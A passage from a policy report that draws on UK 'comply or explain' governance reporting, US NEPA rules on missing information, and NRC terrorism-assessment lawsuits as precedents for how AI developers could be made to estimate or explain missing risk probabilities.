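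Shrives and Brennan compared FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5 and 2011/12, the first years under two revisions of the code. The share of companies that reported a departure from the code fell from 75% to 47%. Explanations grew longer, from 74 words to 87 on average, but the share that gave company-specific reasons fell from 45% to 40%. The hundred largest companies improved and the next 250 got worse. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies took more care because they were more exposed to public attention.

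They also ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chairman and chief executive through plagiarism-detection software. Where the wording matched another company's, the shared text mostly restated the code rather than giving the reason for departing from it. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that companies can write vague explanations without copying one another, so a regulator who searched for duplicate text would probably miss most boilerplate.

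The harshest count came from the regulator, the FRC. Its *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) examined a random sample of 100 companies, which had reported 74 departures, and rated four explanations as high quality. Sixteen companies had departed from Provision 9, which says the chair should be independent on appointment, and none gave a satisfactory reason. One wrote only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

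| Study | What it examined | What counted as good | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcot and colleagues | 1,576 departures, UK, 1998–2004 | Specific, checkable facts about the company | About 20% |
| Seidl and colleagues | Departures by 129 UK companies, reported in 2006 | A reason tied to the company's situation | About 50% |
| RiskMetrics | 1,141 explanations, 18 EU countries, 2009 | "Sufficiently informative" | 39% |
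| Shrives and Brennan | 208 explanations, UK, 2011/12 | Reasons relevant to the particular company | 40% |
| FRC | 74 departures, UK, reviewed in 2020 | High quality, with insight into the company's governance | 5% |

Much of the spread in the last column probably comes from the different standards. An explanation such as "our chairman resigned in March because of illness" would satisfy most of the academics, but the FRC would also want to know how the company was managing in the meantime and when it expected to comply.

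Missing explanations, at least, had become rare. Arcot and colleagues found no explanation in 17% of cases, while the FRC found only one company in its sample that gave no reason for a departure it had declared. But the FRC also found companies that did not declare their departures, including several that wrongly claimed full compliance. One of these had a chair who had been on the board for over 20 years, when the limit was nine. The academic studies mostly started from companies' own lists of departures, so it is unclear whether false claims had become more common or whether the FRC was the first to look for them. Either way, a count of poor explanations leaves out companies that wrongly claimed to comply.

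Auditors had to review whether companies had properly disclosed their compliance with nine of the provisions, but not whether their reasons for not complying were any good. Shrives and Brennan found no case in either period in which an auditor raised a concern, and several auditors cited an out-of-date version of the code in their reports. Audits of the American AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors could become the same formality unless the auditors have to assess the companies' reasons.

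### Can a departure be sound?

Defenders of the system reply that departing from the code can be the right choice. A company with three directors gains nothing by dividing them into committees, and the option to explain exists so that such a company can do something more sensible. On this view, a low rate of departures could be a bad sign, because companies may be adopting arrangements that do not suit them.

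Arcot and Bruno tested part of this argument with share prices. For each year they formed two hypothetical portfolios, one of companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons for departing from the Code, and one of companies that departed with a general reason or none. The first returned about 5% a year more than the second. When they compared companies of similar size and price-to-book ratio, the difference exceeded 12% a year. Companies that departed and explained themselves well earned similar returns to companies that complied.

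The result supports the view that some departures are harmless, but it doesn't show that good explanations cause good returns. A competent board may be better at both running the company and writing about it. The comparison also didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, and Arcot and colleagues say that momentum probably differed between the two groups. Still, a shareholder could have used the quality of an explanation as an easy test of whether a board was competent.

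### Investors seldom punish a weak explanation

Few shareholders seem to have read the explanations and applied that test. If many had, they would have bought shares in the first group and sold shares in the second until the difference in returns had largely disappeared, but it persisted at 12% a year.

In a 2002 McKinsey survey cited by Seidl and colleagues, fund managers said they would pay an average premium of 14% for well-governed companies in Europe and North America. However, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied 18 FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the code and, in Shrives and Brennan's summary, concluded that investors used share price performance as a proxy when they judged departures, so a company whose shares were doing well could depart from the code as it liked. The sample was small, and Seidl and colleagues criticise the study's analysis of explanations as unsystematic.

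Morrison, a British supermarket chain, fits that conclusion closely. For years it departed from six of the eight provisions that Arcot and colleagues examined. It had no non-executive directors and no audit committee, and it wrote that its directors were "mindful of the provisions". Its published explanations were as weak when profits were good as they were later, but shareholders apparently did not object at the time. In 2004 Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. Shareholders pressed for change only after profits fell. Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. Meanwhile, its shares had fallen behind the FTSE 100 by nearly 40%.

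Hooghiemstra (2012), as summarised by Shrives and Brennan, scored the explanations in 331 annual reports of Dutch listed companies. Companies with weaker boards, fewer analysts following them and more dispersed ownership gave less informative explanations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that companies write explanations more carefully when they expect someone to scrutinise them.

Changes in share ownership have made investors less likely to read companies' explanations carefully. In the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, a former supporter of comply or explain from the fund manager Standard Life Investments argues that it has passed its "sell-by date". Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to question any of them. A company that departs from one of the current code's 41 provisions therefore risks criticism, with little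 chance that anyone will weigh its reasons. The FRC (2026) acknowledges that companies, investors and their advisers have come to view departures with suspicion, and that companies respond by declaring full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better.

So investors do put some pressure on companies that depart from the Code, but the pressure doesn't depend on how good a company's reason is. If readers of AI safety frameworks did the same, they would count the missing numbers and ignore the explanations. A developer that had seriously tried and failed to estimate a risk would look worse than one that had made a number up.

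### What regulators came to ask for

The European Commission's *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011) concluded from the RiskMetrics study that most explanations were unsatisfactory and that many countries did too little to monitor them. It considered the Swedish code as a model. Swedish companies had to name the rule they had departed from, give the reason, and describe what they had done instead.

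The Commission's non-binding Recommendation 2014/208/EU went further. It recommended that, for each departure, a company explain how and why it had departed and how it had made the decision internally. If the departure was temporary, the company should state when it expected to comply. If it had adopted an alternative, it should explain how this achieved the aim of the original provision. The item about internal decisions is unusual and would be valuable for AI, because readers would learn whether specialists had tried and failed to estimate a risk, or whether somebody had decided beforehand not to publish a figure.

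The FRC's 2021 guidance set out five criteria. A company should:

- describe the background to the departure
- give a convincing rationale for its alternative
- consider the risks and how it will reduce them
- state whether and when it intends to comply
- write so that readers can understand the explanation and find it persuasive

The third criterion requires more than most people would expect of an explanation. A company that keeps the same chair for 15 years has to admit that this may weaken challenge on the board and describe what it is doing about that risk.

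These criteria had little effect at first. The FRC had published a similar list in 2012, covering background, rationale, mitigation of risks and a time limit, but eight years later it found only four good explanations among 74. According to Arthur Cox's *FRC annual review of corporate governance reporting* (2021), the FRC was disappointed to find no significant improvement in November 2021, after the new guidance, and most explanations still lacked supporting information or used stock language. The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed* describes another annual review, in which the FRC found that companies were disclosing departures more openly but that their explanations were often unclear.

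By 2024 fewer companies were departing from the code, and the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes this mainly to pensions. The code had introduced a provision that executives' pension contributions should be in line with the workforce's. Many companies could not comply immediately because of existing contracts, which they moved away from over several years. Comply or explain suits this kind of obstacle well, because "we will comply when the finance director's contract ends in 2023" is short and specific, and readers can check in 2023 whether the company has complied. The FRC had complained that many companies gave no such date.

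The latest review is more encouraging. The FRC (2025) looked at 100 companies and reported that those departing from the code were increasingly giving clear, meaningful explanations specific to their circumstances. This is probably a real improvement, although the FRC runs the system it was judging and praised the system's flexibility in the same announcement. The improvement also came 13 years after the first list of criteria.

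The FRC's current guidance, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), still mentions companies that wrongly claimed full compliance and describes the reasons given under Provision 9 as often vague. It is also less demanding than the 2021 version. In 2021 the FRC expected companies "to address all the criteria". It now calls the five criteria "a helpful checklist" and leaves companies to decide how far each one applies. The FRC has also dropped its warning that shareholders' support is no substitute for a full explanation. It seems to have concluded that fear of departing from the Code is now a bigger problem than poor reasons, and it asks investors to take well-explained departures into account positively when they vote. A company could again offer a thin explanation and point out that it has consulted the checklist.

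### Provision 29

Provision 29 of the 2024 code is more relevant to AI risk than most of the other provisions, which concern who sits on which committee. Under Provision 29, the board should review the company's risk management and internal controls at least once a year and describe in the annual report how it did so. The board should then declare whether the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not and what it is doing to fix them. As with the rest of the code, a company may depart from the provision if it explains why.

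The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, a year later than the rest of the 2024 edition, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2025) and Conventus Law. A company whose financial year follows the calendar will therefore make its first required declaration in the annual report it publishes in early 2027. It is too early to tell whether boards will write anything useful.

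A clear strength of the design is that it lets shareholders judge a board's testing even when the board has not estimated the probability of a risk. Suppose a retailer's board declares that its controls against cyberattack were effective on 31 December, and in January criminals get in through a weakness present since the summer. Shareholders would know that the board's testing had been inadequate. An AI developer could make a similar declaration about the safeguards behind a "low" rating, such as the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons.

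The provision's main weakness is that each board decides which of its controls are material, so a board can narrow its declaration by counting fewer controls as material. The provision also doesn't require an outside auditor to confirm the declaration, so a board can test its controls lightly.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A company can comply with almost any provision of the governance code at a known cost. It can hire a second person to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive, or appoint a few directors to an audit committee. British companies therefore comply with most provisions and explain the few exceptions. An AI developer may be unable to produce a defensible probability of loss of control, however much it spends. If so, it would have to explain nearly every missing probability at first, and the quality of the explanations would matter much more than it has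 in Britain. But departing from the requirement might carry less stigma, because every developer would be doing it.

False compliance is also easier to detect in corporate governance than in AI safety. The FRC could expose the company with the long-serving chair by checking when the chair joined the board, but there is no similar record for checking an estimate that the chance of a model-assisted attack is 0.1% a year. British companies that disliked explaining mostly complied instead, which at least changed their governance. The same pressure could lead AI companies to publish unsupported numbers, so readers would need to see how a company arrived at a figure as well as why it omitted one.

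The biggest difference is who judges the explanations. The governance code exists mainly to protect shareholders, who mostly risk their own money if they ignore a bad explanation. But most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill own no shares in the company whose model helped cause it. Shareholders would lose no more than they had invested, and before the disaster they might profit from a company that released models quickly and with little scrutiny. Seidl and colleagues argue that comply or explain needs powerful external monitors to be effective. For AI, that suggests a public body such as the EU's AI Office, which can demand a company's reasoning and act on it.

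Such a body could read explanations more closely than British shareholders can. Only a dozen or so companies publish substantial frameworks, so a small team could read every explanation each year, while no index fund could do so for the thousands of companies it invests in.

It would also have to act earlier than Morrison's shareholders did. They waited for four profit warnings and lost money because of the delay, but the company survived and they reformed its board within a year. Smaller AI incidents might serve as similar warnings, but if the first incident killed thousands of people, the harm could not be undone.

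## Missing information in US environmental impact statements

Opponents of a US federal project can sue if the government has explained the project's environmental effects badly, a remedy British shareholders never had under the governance code. From 1978, a federal rule also set out what agencies had to write when they lacked the information to predict a harm. The version in force from 1986 to 2025 is probably the closest legal precedent for the second half of the two-part rule. Agencies had to account for what they did not know, but they never had to state a probability, and they could go ahead with a harmful project once they had described the harm properly.

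### The Act and the impact statement

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. It was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a government overview. Before a federal agency builds, funds or approves something that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a detailed statement of the foreseeable effects, unavoidable harms and alternatives. The agency first circulates a draft, collects comments from other agencies and the public, and responds to them in the final version.

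Section 102(2)(B) of the National Environmental Policy Act (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) requires agencies to develop methods that give "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration alongside economic and technical factors. Without such methods, an agency planning a dam might treat the beauty of the flooded valley as worth nothing because, unlike the electricity, it has no price. The section doesn't set a weight for these values or require agencies to explain why they left them unquantified. The Act also doesn't require the cost-benefit analysis that presidents have separately demanded for major regulations.

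Congress left it to the courts to decide how agencies should deal with effects they could not predict, which is a different problem from putting a value on a known loss. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that an agency could not use uncertainty about effects as a reason not to write an impact statement. The court considered it part of a statement's purpose to show how much was unknown.

### The worst-case rule

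The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, issued binding regulations in November 1978. One of them, 40 CFR 1502.22, required agencies to disclose gaps in their information. If the missing information was essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to obtain it. If the cost was too high, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency could still proceed, but it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm and describe the worst case, with "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence". In a statement on a proposed oil port, for example, the worst case was a tanker losing its entire cargo.

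Seven years later the council could find no record of why it had chosen the worst-case rule. In the Federal Register (1985), it supposed that the rule was meant to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight. That danger is real, and the rule did address it, because an agency that has described the loss of a whole cargo of oil cannot easily ignore the possibility.

But agencies and businesses complained that a worst case analysis could go on forever, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a risk perception researcher, told the council that the requirement had no discernible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty, and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council also objected to a 1984 appeals court ruling on the Bureau of Land Management's plan to spray federal forests with herbicides. The court ordered the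 bureau to write an analysis that assumed the herbicides caused cancer. The bureau protested that this would be guesswork, because no credible data showed that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose. The council agreed, though a sceptic might add that the bureau was judging the evidence against its own plan.

The council first considered a probability threshold below which agencies could skip the analysis. It dropped the idea in 1984 after critics warned that a threshold would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters, and it proposed a new rule in 1985. Of the 184 comments it received, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Most commenters wanted a change. One asked whether worst-case analysis was really impossible, or whether agencies were resisting it because they did not want to admit the harms of their favoured programmes. The council replied that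 worst-case analysis was possible but was a flawed technique.

### Four statements in place of a worst case

The final rule, published in the Federal Register (1986), kept the duties to admit a gap and to fill it if the cost was not exorbitant. If the agency could not fill the gap, its impact statement had to contain:

1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable
2. a statement of how the information was relevant to evaluating the harm
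3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using theory or methods that scientists generally accept

The rule distinguished "incomplete" information, which was too expensive to obtain, from "unavailable" information, which no one could obtain. An agency could not use either label for information it hadn't looked for. Agencies still had considerable latitude, because they judged for themselves what was too expensive and could take delay and staff time into account.

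The third statement had to include "responsible opposing views", meaning scientifically credible positions that the agency did not share. The council wanted to stop an agency from "simply selecting one concept which supports its particular view". An AI developer under the same duty would have to publish the arguments of any competent critic who thought its "low" risk rating was wrong.

Some commenters asked the council to make agencies state how probable each impact was. The council refused, though it encouraged agencies to include probabilities that were "relatively reliable" and would help readers. It also declined to prescribe a method such as risk assessment, because gaps in information varied widely and any method might soon be out of date. Abolishing the worst-case requirement therefore removed the only part of the rule that had required anything like a probability. Agencies now had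 to explain which facts they lacked, but they could leave out probabilities without giving a reason.

The rule explicitly required agencies to evaluate catastrophes "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason". The last phrase comes from court decisions that excused agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences. The council argued that agencies would concentrate on the harms of greatest concern to the public, and that this would do more than the worst-case rule to prevent disasters like the one at Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984.

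Under the 1985 proposal, an agency would have had duties only if a harm had credible scientific support, so it could have said nothing about a harm it considered far-fetched. In the final version, the council made missing information the trigger for those duties and credibility the standard for the analysis that followed. This was a clear improvement, but the rule still excluded catastrophes with no credible evidence behind them. A harm may lack evidence because it cannot happen or because nobody has studied it. Courts later disagreed about terrorist attacks on nuclear sites. A developer that regarded loss of control as pure conjecture could have used the same exemption to leave it out.

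### A deer herd and a ski resort

In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The largest migratory deer herd in the state wintered in the valley below. The Forest Service could predict how the ski runs would affect the deer. The larger threat was the houses and shops that would follow, and nobody knew where landowners would build them.

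The Forest Service released its final impact statement in 1984, under the old rule. The table sorts the statement's information about the deer under the four headings of the 1986 rule. The details come from *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the lawsuit over the resort.

| Required statement | Entry for the deer herd |
|---|---|
| What is missing | Where public and private land in the valley would be developed. |
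| Why it matters | Building on winter range and across migration routes would be the main cause of losses. |
| Existing evidence | The ski area would take 5% to 10% of the summer range. The state's game department put the herd at more than 30,000 and thought that it could shrink by over 50%, costing businesses more than $3 million a year. |
| The agency's evaluation | The herd might shrink by 15%. Effects outside the resort are difficult to estimate. |

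The entry is much more useful than "impact on wildlife: moderate", because a reader learns that two government bodies' estimates differed by more than 10,000 deer, and what the difference depended on. But the fourth statement ought to explain why the Forest Service expected 15% and not 50%, for example by giving the number of new houses assumed, and the Court's account of the document includes no such reason. Neither body estimated how likely its figure was. The 1986 rule also did not require an agency to say when better information might arrive. The Forest Service could have promised a new estimate once the county had settled its zoning, as the company in the invented water-utility example promised one after the incident reports in March.

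### What the courts enforced

Courts ask whether an agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences of its decision. Four organisations sued the Forest Service, arguing that it had not. A magistrate upheld the impact statement, although he or she found that its treatment of protective measures amounted to "not much more" than a list. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision and required a worst-case analysis for the deer herd and a complete plan for protecting it.

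By then the council had abolished the worst-case rule, but the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement came from the Act itself and that the council could not remove it. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes two cases in which the court ordered worst-case analyses after the rule was abolished. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Ninth Circuit's view. It held that earlier judges had required agencies to describe uncertain harms but had never required them to analyze the worst case.

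The Court held more broadly that the Act prescribes a process and no particular result. It "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose 15%, 50% or all of the deer, as long as it had properly identified and evaluated the loss. It also had to discuss protective measures in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm would be, but did not have to adopt any.

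A law that worked like this would let an AI company release a model that might kill thousands of people, as long as the company first published a careful account of that risk. The Court nevertheless expected that having to gather and publish the information would almost certainly affect what agencies decided. The EU's AI Office has more power than such a law would give it, because it can refuse to accept a company's reasons for taking a risk.

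### The changes of 2025

Most of these arrangements ended in 2025. In January President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the council had issued its regulations, and in April the council withdrew all of them, including the rule on missing information. By early July the Interior, Energy and Agriculture departments and several other agencies had issued their own new procedures. Many agencies moved much of the detail into handbooks, which are easier to change than regulations. No government-wide regulation now requires the four statements, so an agency's duty to explain missing information depends largely on its own procedures. The Act still requires a statement of reasonably foreseeable effects, and since 2023 it has also required agencies to use reliable data and ensure the scientific integrity of their analysis.

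In May 2025, the Supreme Court made weak impact statements harder to challenge. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, mainly to carry crude oil. An appeals court ruled that the Board should have considered the effects of drilling more oil at one end of the journey and refining it at the other. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 because the drilling and refining projects were separate from the railway in time and place. Courts reviewing an impact statement must now give the agency substantial deference. This generally includes deference to an agency's decision to leave out the effects of separate projects, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide "Substantial Deference" to Agencies* (2025).

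Even a proven error in an impact statement may no longer stop a project. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead despite such errors. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a review for the Cato Institute, write that the modern era of environmental law ended with the *Seven County* decision, at least for NEPA.

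An agency that can decide which effects belong to its project can reduce how much it has to explain, just as an AI company can by identifying fewer risks. The Board could treat the drilling as someone else's project even though it was the reason for building the railway. An AI developer could make the same argument about what criminals do with its model.

### How the predictions turned out

Federal agencies wrote more than 10,000 impact statements in the Act's first decade, but few researchers checked whether the forecasts had come true. In *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making*, Culhane (1987) reports an audit he did with H. Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher. They drew a random sample of statements filed between 1974 and 1978 and chose 29 whose projects had gone ahead, including dams, highways, housing and power plants. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, and the team checked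 239 of them against records, measurements and interviews.

Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained a number, and almost two-thirds were purely verbal. Just one gave a numerical probability, and for 87%, readers had to infer the likelihood from words such as "will" or "could". Only about a quarter stated explicitly how significant the impact would be, and those were seven times more likely to describe it as insignificant than significant.

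Of the 239 forecasts that the team checked, 65 came close to what happened and only 15 were plainly wrong. Others got the size of an impact wrong, or predicted one that never clearly appeared. Another 64, more than a quarter of the total, were too vague to test properly and counted as correct only because the outcome fell within their wide range. Each of these vague forecasts still earned three points out of four, which was generous. Forecasts about controversial impacts, where readers most needed accuracy, had the lowest average score.

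One of the vague forecasts concerned a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota. According to its impact statement, the local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the children who would move in. Enrolment at the nearest school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so it could have doubled without contradicting the forecast. A statement on a new suburb in Virginia asserted that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a police firing range next to the houses. In April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit homes and gardens there. Neither forecast contained a number, but the second ruled out a specific event, so it was clearly wrong once that event happened. A qualitative assessment of an AI risk could be testable in the same way.

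The audit's sample predates the 1978 regulations, so it cannot show whether the rules on missing information helped. It does show what agencies wrote when they had a general duty to describe effects but no specific duty to explain gaps in their information. Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements covered only quantified, testable predictions and found them 44% accurate on average. Predictions were less accurate where the harm turned out worse than expected. Requiring numbers would therefore have made more forecasts testable, but many of the numbers would have been inaccurate.

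The Norwegian study *Prediksjoner, usikkerhet og etterprøvbarhet i fagutredninger og konsekvensutredninger* (Tennøy, Kværner and Gjerstad, 2003) examined what happens to uncertainty as predictions move from specialists to decision-makers. It compared predictions with outcomes in 14 cases involving transport, air pollution and groundwater. Many of the predictions were fairly accurate, and 12 of the 15 for transport fell within 30% of the actual figure. But the groundwater effects at Oslo's new airport were far greater than anyone had expected.

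In the study, 11 of 15 technical reports described the uncertainty in their predictions at least briefly, but only 4 of 11 impact statements and 6 of 13 planning and decision documents did. The specialists had often disclosed their doubts, but the people who summarised their work left them out. The same team's 2006 study of 22 cases also found that decision-makers often did not know about the uncertainty. The same could easily happen when an AI company summarises its technical staff's work for publication, so a duty to explain should apply to the document that decision-makers and the public read.

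### Long documents and changed projects

Critics of NEPA often say that agencies write impact statements to withstand lawsuits, adding every topic that an opponent might accuse them of omitting, and that the documents become too long to be useful. The statement for the ski resort had almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices. The one for the Utah railway ran to more than 3,600 pages, and the appeals court still found something missing. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, but the limit excludes appendices, so agencies can move the excess there.

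Culhane's audit suggests that the statements' length did not make them precise. Part of the reason is that an agency could lose a lawsuit for omitting an effect but faced no penalty if a forecast proved wrong, so the safest course was to mention everything and predict little. The council similarly complained that the worst-case rule had led agencies to spend time on analyses that no decision-maker found useful.

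However, agencies in Culhane's sample mostly kept their promises to limit harm, and 22 of the 35 that the team checked closely matched what had happened. For example, the Army's engineers promised to keep vibration at the nearest building below a stated limit when they blasted rock from a shipping channel near Boston. A contractor measured every blast, and nearly all stayed under half the limit. The contractor also found that a small child jumping on a carpeted floor shook the house about as much as the limit allowed. This promise was easy to check because it specified a limit, a place and a measurement.

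The process could also bring in people an agency might otherwise have ignored. Friesema and Culhane, in *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, are among the scholars who attribute NEPA's benefits mainly to this outside scrutiny rather than to better science. The ski resort case fits their view, as the 50% estimate came from the state game department's comment on the draft. After the final statement, federal, state and county bodies signed an agreement to reduce the harm, although the Ninth Circuit thought its objectives were vague. Ackerman, a lawyer writing about the Forest Service, argues that NEPA sped up a change in the agency that social pressure had already begun.

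It is harder to show how often a statement changes a decision. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) credit impact assessment with forcing a hard look at projects and helping affected parties coordinate, but also report criticism that it ignores politics and rests on an unrealistic model of how people make decisions. Teigland (2000), in *Impact Assessments as Policy and Learning Instrument*, cites reviews that found it less effective than intended. Nordregio, a Nordic research institute, studied five large projects in the region and found that assessment had clearly influenced one, seemed to have had little influence on three, and had an unclear role in the fifth. Five projects are too few to establish a general rate, and American agencies face a different legal system, but the result is a reason to doubt the Supreme Court's view that the process almost certainly affects the decision.

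## The lawsuits over terrorism at nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, argued for more than twenty years that it could leave sabotage and terrorism out of its environmental reviews, partly on the grounds that nobody could quantify the risk. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it could. One rejected the NRC's reasons and made it write an assessment for a site in California. The NRC kept the most important parts of that assessment secret, and there is no sign that the assessment changed any safeguard.

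### The Limerick plant

Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, challenged the licence of the Limerick nuclear plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia, partly because the NRC's impact statement had left out sabotage and had not considered equipment that could reduce the harm from a severe accident. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the group on the equipment and against it on sabotage.

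A severe accident is one that substantially damages the reactor core. The NRC had treated such accidents as too unlikely to analyse until 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. For Limerick it estimated their risk using probabilistic risk assessment, which models chains of failures and how likely each one is. But it refused to consider extra equipment such as a filtered vent, which relieves pressure inside the containment building while trapping radioactive solids. It relied on a general policy statement that existing plants posed "no undue risk", and its lawyers added in court that severe accidents were too "remote and speculative" to need review.

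The court rejected both arguments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had never found that severe accidents were remote, and it had spent $50 million studying them. The policy statement didn't assess whether any of the equipment would work or what it would cost. It also ignored location, although the NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000. The NRC published the missing study six months after the ruling and also considered such equipment in later reviews.

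On sabotage, the NRC relied on the lack of a numerical risk estimate. Its staff wrote that analysing sabotage was "beyond the state of the art of probabilistic risk assessment", and that any extra risk fell within the uncertainty of the accident estimates. An NRC appeal board added that no known principle would let anyone predict sabotage "like the next high tide". The group's side had evidence of at least eleven acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981, but the NRC considered this insufficient.

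Two of the three judges deferred to the NRC. They wrote that the "mere assertion of unquantifiability" does not excuse an agency from considering a risk. But they held that critics had to propose a workable method of analysis, and that this group had not done so.

Judge Scirica dissented, objecting that the NRC had cited no studies of sabotage and had not shown that it had tried to improve its methods. The court was therefore taking "on blind faith" that the agency had attempted an assessment and failed. The NRC had claimed that the risk could not be estimated, but the record showed only that it had not been. Scirica wanted the agency to justify the missing estimate, and the two-part rule for AI would likewise put that burden on the company.

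The plant's owner made several design changes as a direct result of the probabilistic assessment, which covered fires and earthquakes but not sabotage. An equally serious study of sabotage might have led to more changes, but nobody knows what they would have been.

### Four reasons for not assessing an attack

In December 2001 the utility PG&E applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks beside its two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, and others asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site. The NRC refused on four grounds. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that none of them was reasonable.

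| The NRC's ground | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too far removed from the decision to license a storage site. | The NRC cannot dismiss attacks as "remote and highly speculative" while it carries out a "top to bottom" security review against them. |
| Nobody can determine the risk, so an analysis would be meaningless. | An agency can analyse how an attack might happen, and what it would do, without knowing how probable it is. |
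| The law does not require a worst-case analysis. | That is true, but the groups had asked for the range of likely effects and not for the most extreme one. |
| A public process is the wrong place for sensitive security issues. | Secrecy can change the procedure but does not remove the duty. The public can still contribute information. |

In its second ground, the NRC not only refused to give a number but also claimed that "even qualitative assessment would be highly speculative". The court found this claim hard to reconcile with the NRC's own practice. Since 1977 the NRC had required nuclear plants to prepare for a hypothetical attack by a specified number of people with specified training and weapons. In 1983 it had recommended that, where data on events such as sabotage were scarce, analysts use expert judgement, expressed as either subjective probabilities or qualitative assessments.

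The court concluded that nothing in NEPA lets an agency drop a possible consequence "by labeling the risk as 'unquantifiable'". It cited Scirica's 1989 dissent for this point, and its ruling made that argument law in the western states.

The judges also argued, less convincingly, that the NRC could have quantified the risk. They cited the national terrorism alert level and a commercial index of terrorist activity. Neither gives the probability of an attack on a particular storage site, the figure the NRC had said it could not produce.

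PG&E asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, one question was whether the NRC had to consider an attack "even if the risk is not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Court declined to hear the case in 2007, leaving that question unanswered.

### Who causes a terrorist attack?

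Two years later the other appeals court, the Third Circuit, took the NRC's side in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence for 20 years. The court held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision. It considered the causal chain too long here, because an attack required a criminal to act and every agency responsible for preventing terrorism to fail. The NRC also had no authority over the airspace above the plant.

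The test came from a Supreme Court case about Three Mile Island, in which residents wanted the NRC to consider the psychological harm of restarting the plant. The Ninth Circuit had thought that case irrelevant because it concerned the link between a physical risk and people's fear of it, whereas the Diablo Canyon dispute was about whether licensing the site could lead to an attack. The Third Circuit rejected this distinction, but noted that building a new site might have a closer link to an attack than relicensing an old plant.

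An AI developer could use two points from the Third Circuit's reasoning to leave a model-assisted pandemic out of its assessment. The judges cited their earlier decision that fertiliser manufacturers were not responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, because the terrorists' actions broke the chain of causation. They also counted it in the NRC's favour that nobody had ever attacked a nuclear facility from the air. However, the court gave a lot of weight to control, and a developer has far more control over what its model will help people do than the NRC has over aircraft.

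The Third Circuit's second reason for ruling against New Jersey was that the NRC had already done the assessment. In a 1996 general study for licence renewals, the NRC wrote that the threat of sabotage "cannot be accurately quantified" but that the risk was "small", and that an attack would release no more radiation than a severe accident. New Jersey quoted the 1989 warning that an agency can't simply assert that a risk is unquantifiable. The judges agreed that this was the law, but again held that the challenger had to show how the NRC could do better. They therefore accepted a verbal rating and a comparison with accidents as sufficient.

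The conflict between the two circuits lasted for years. The Ninth Circuit has applied its 2006 ruling beyond nuclear sites. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), it held that the Navy had to address a possible terrorist attack on a site it owned in downtown San Diego, and then accepted the Navy's review. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the Utah railway did not concern terrorism, but the deference it requires probably strengthens the Third Circuit's position on causation. It has less bearing on the argument that the risk cannot be quantified. An agency that leaves terrorism out of its review today would do better to argue that it does not cause attacks than that it cannot quantify their risk.

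### The assessment the NRC had to write

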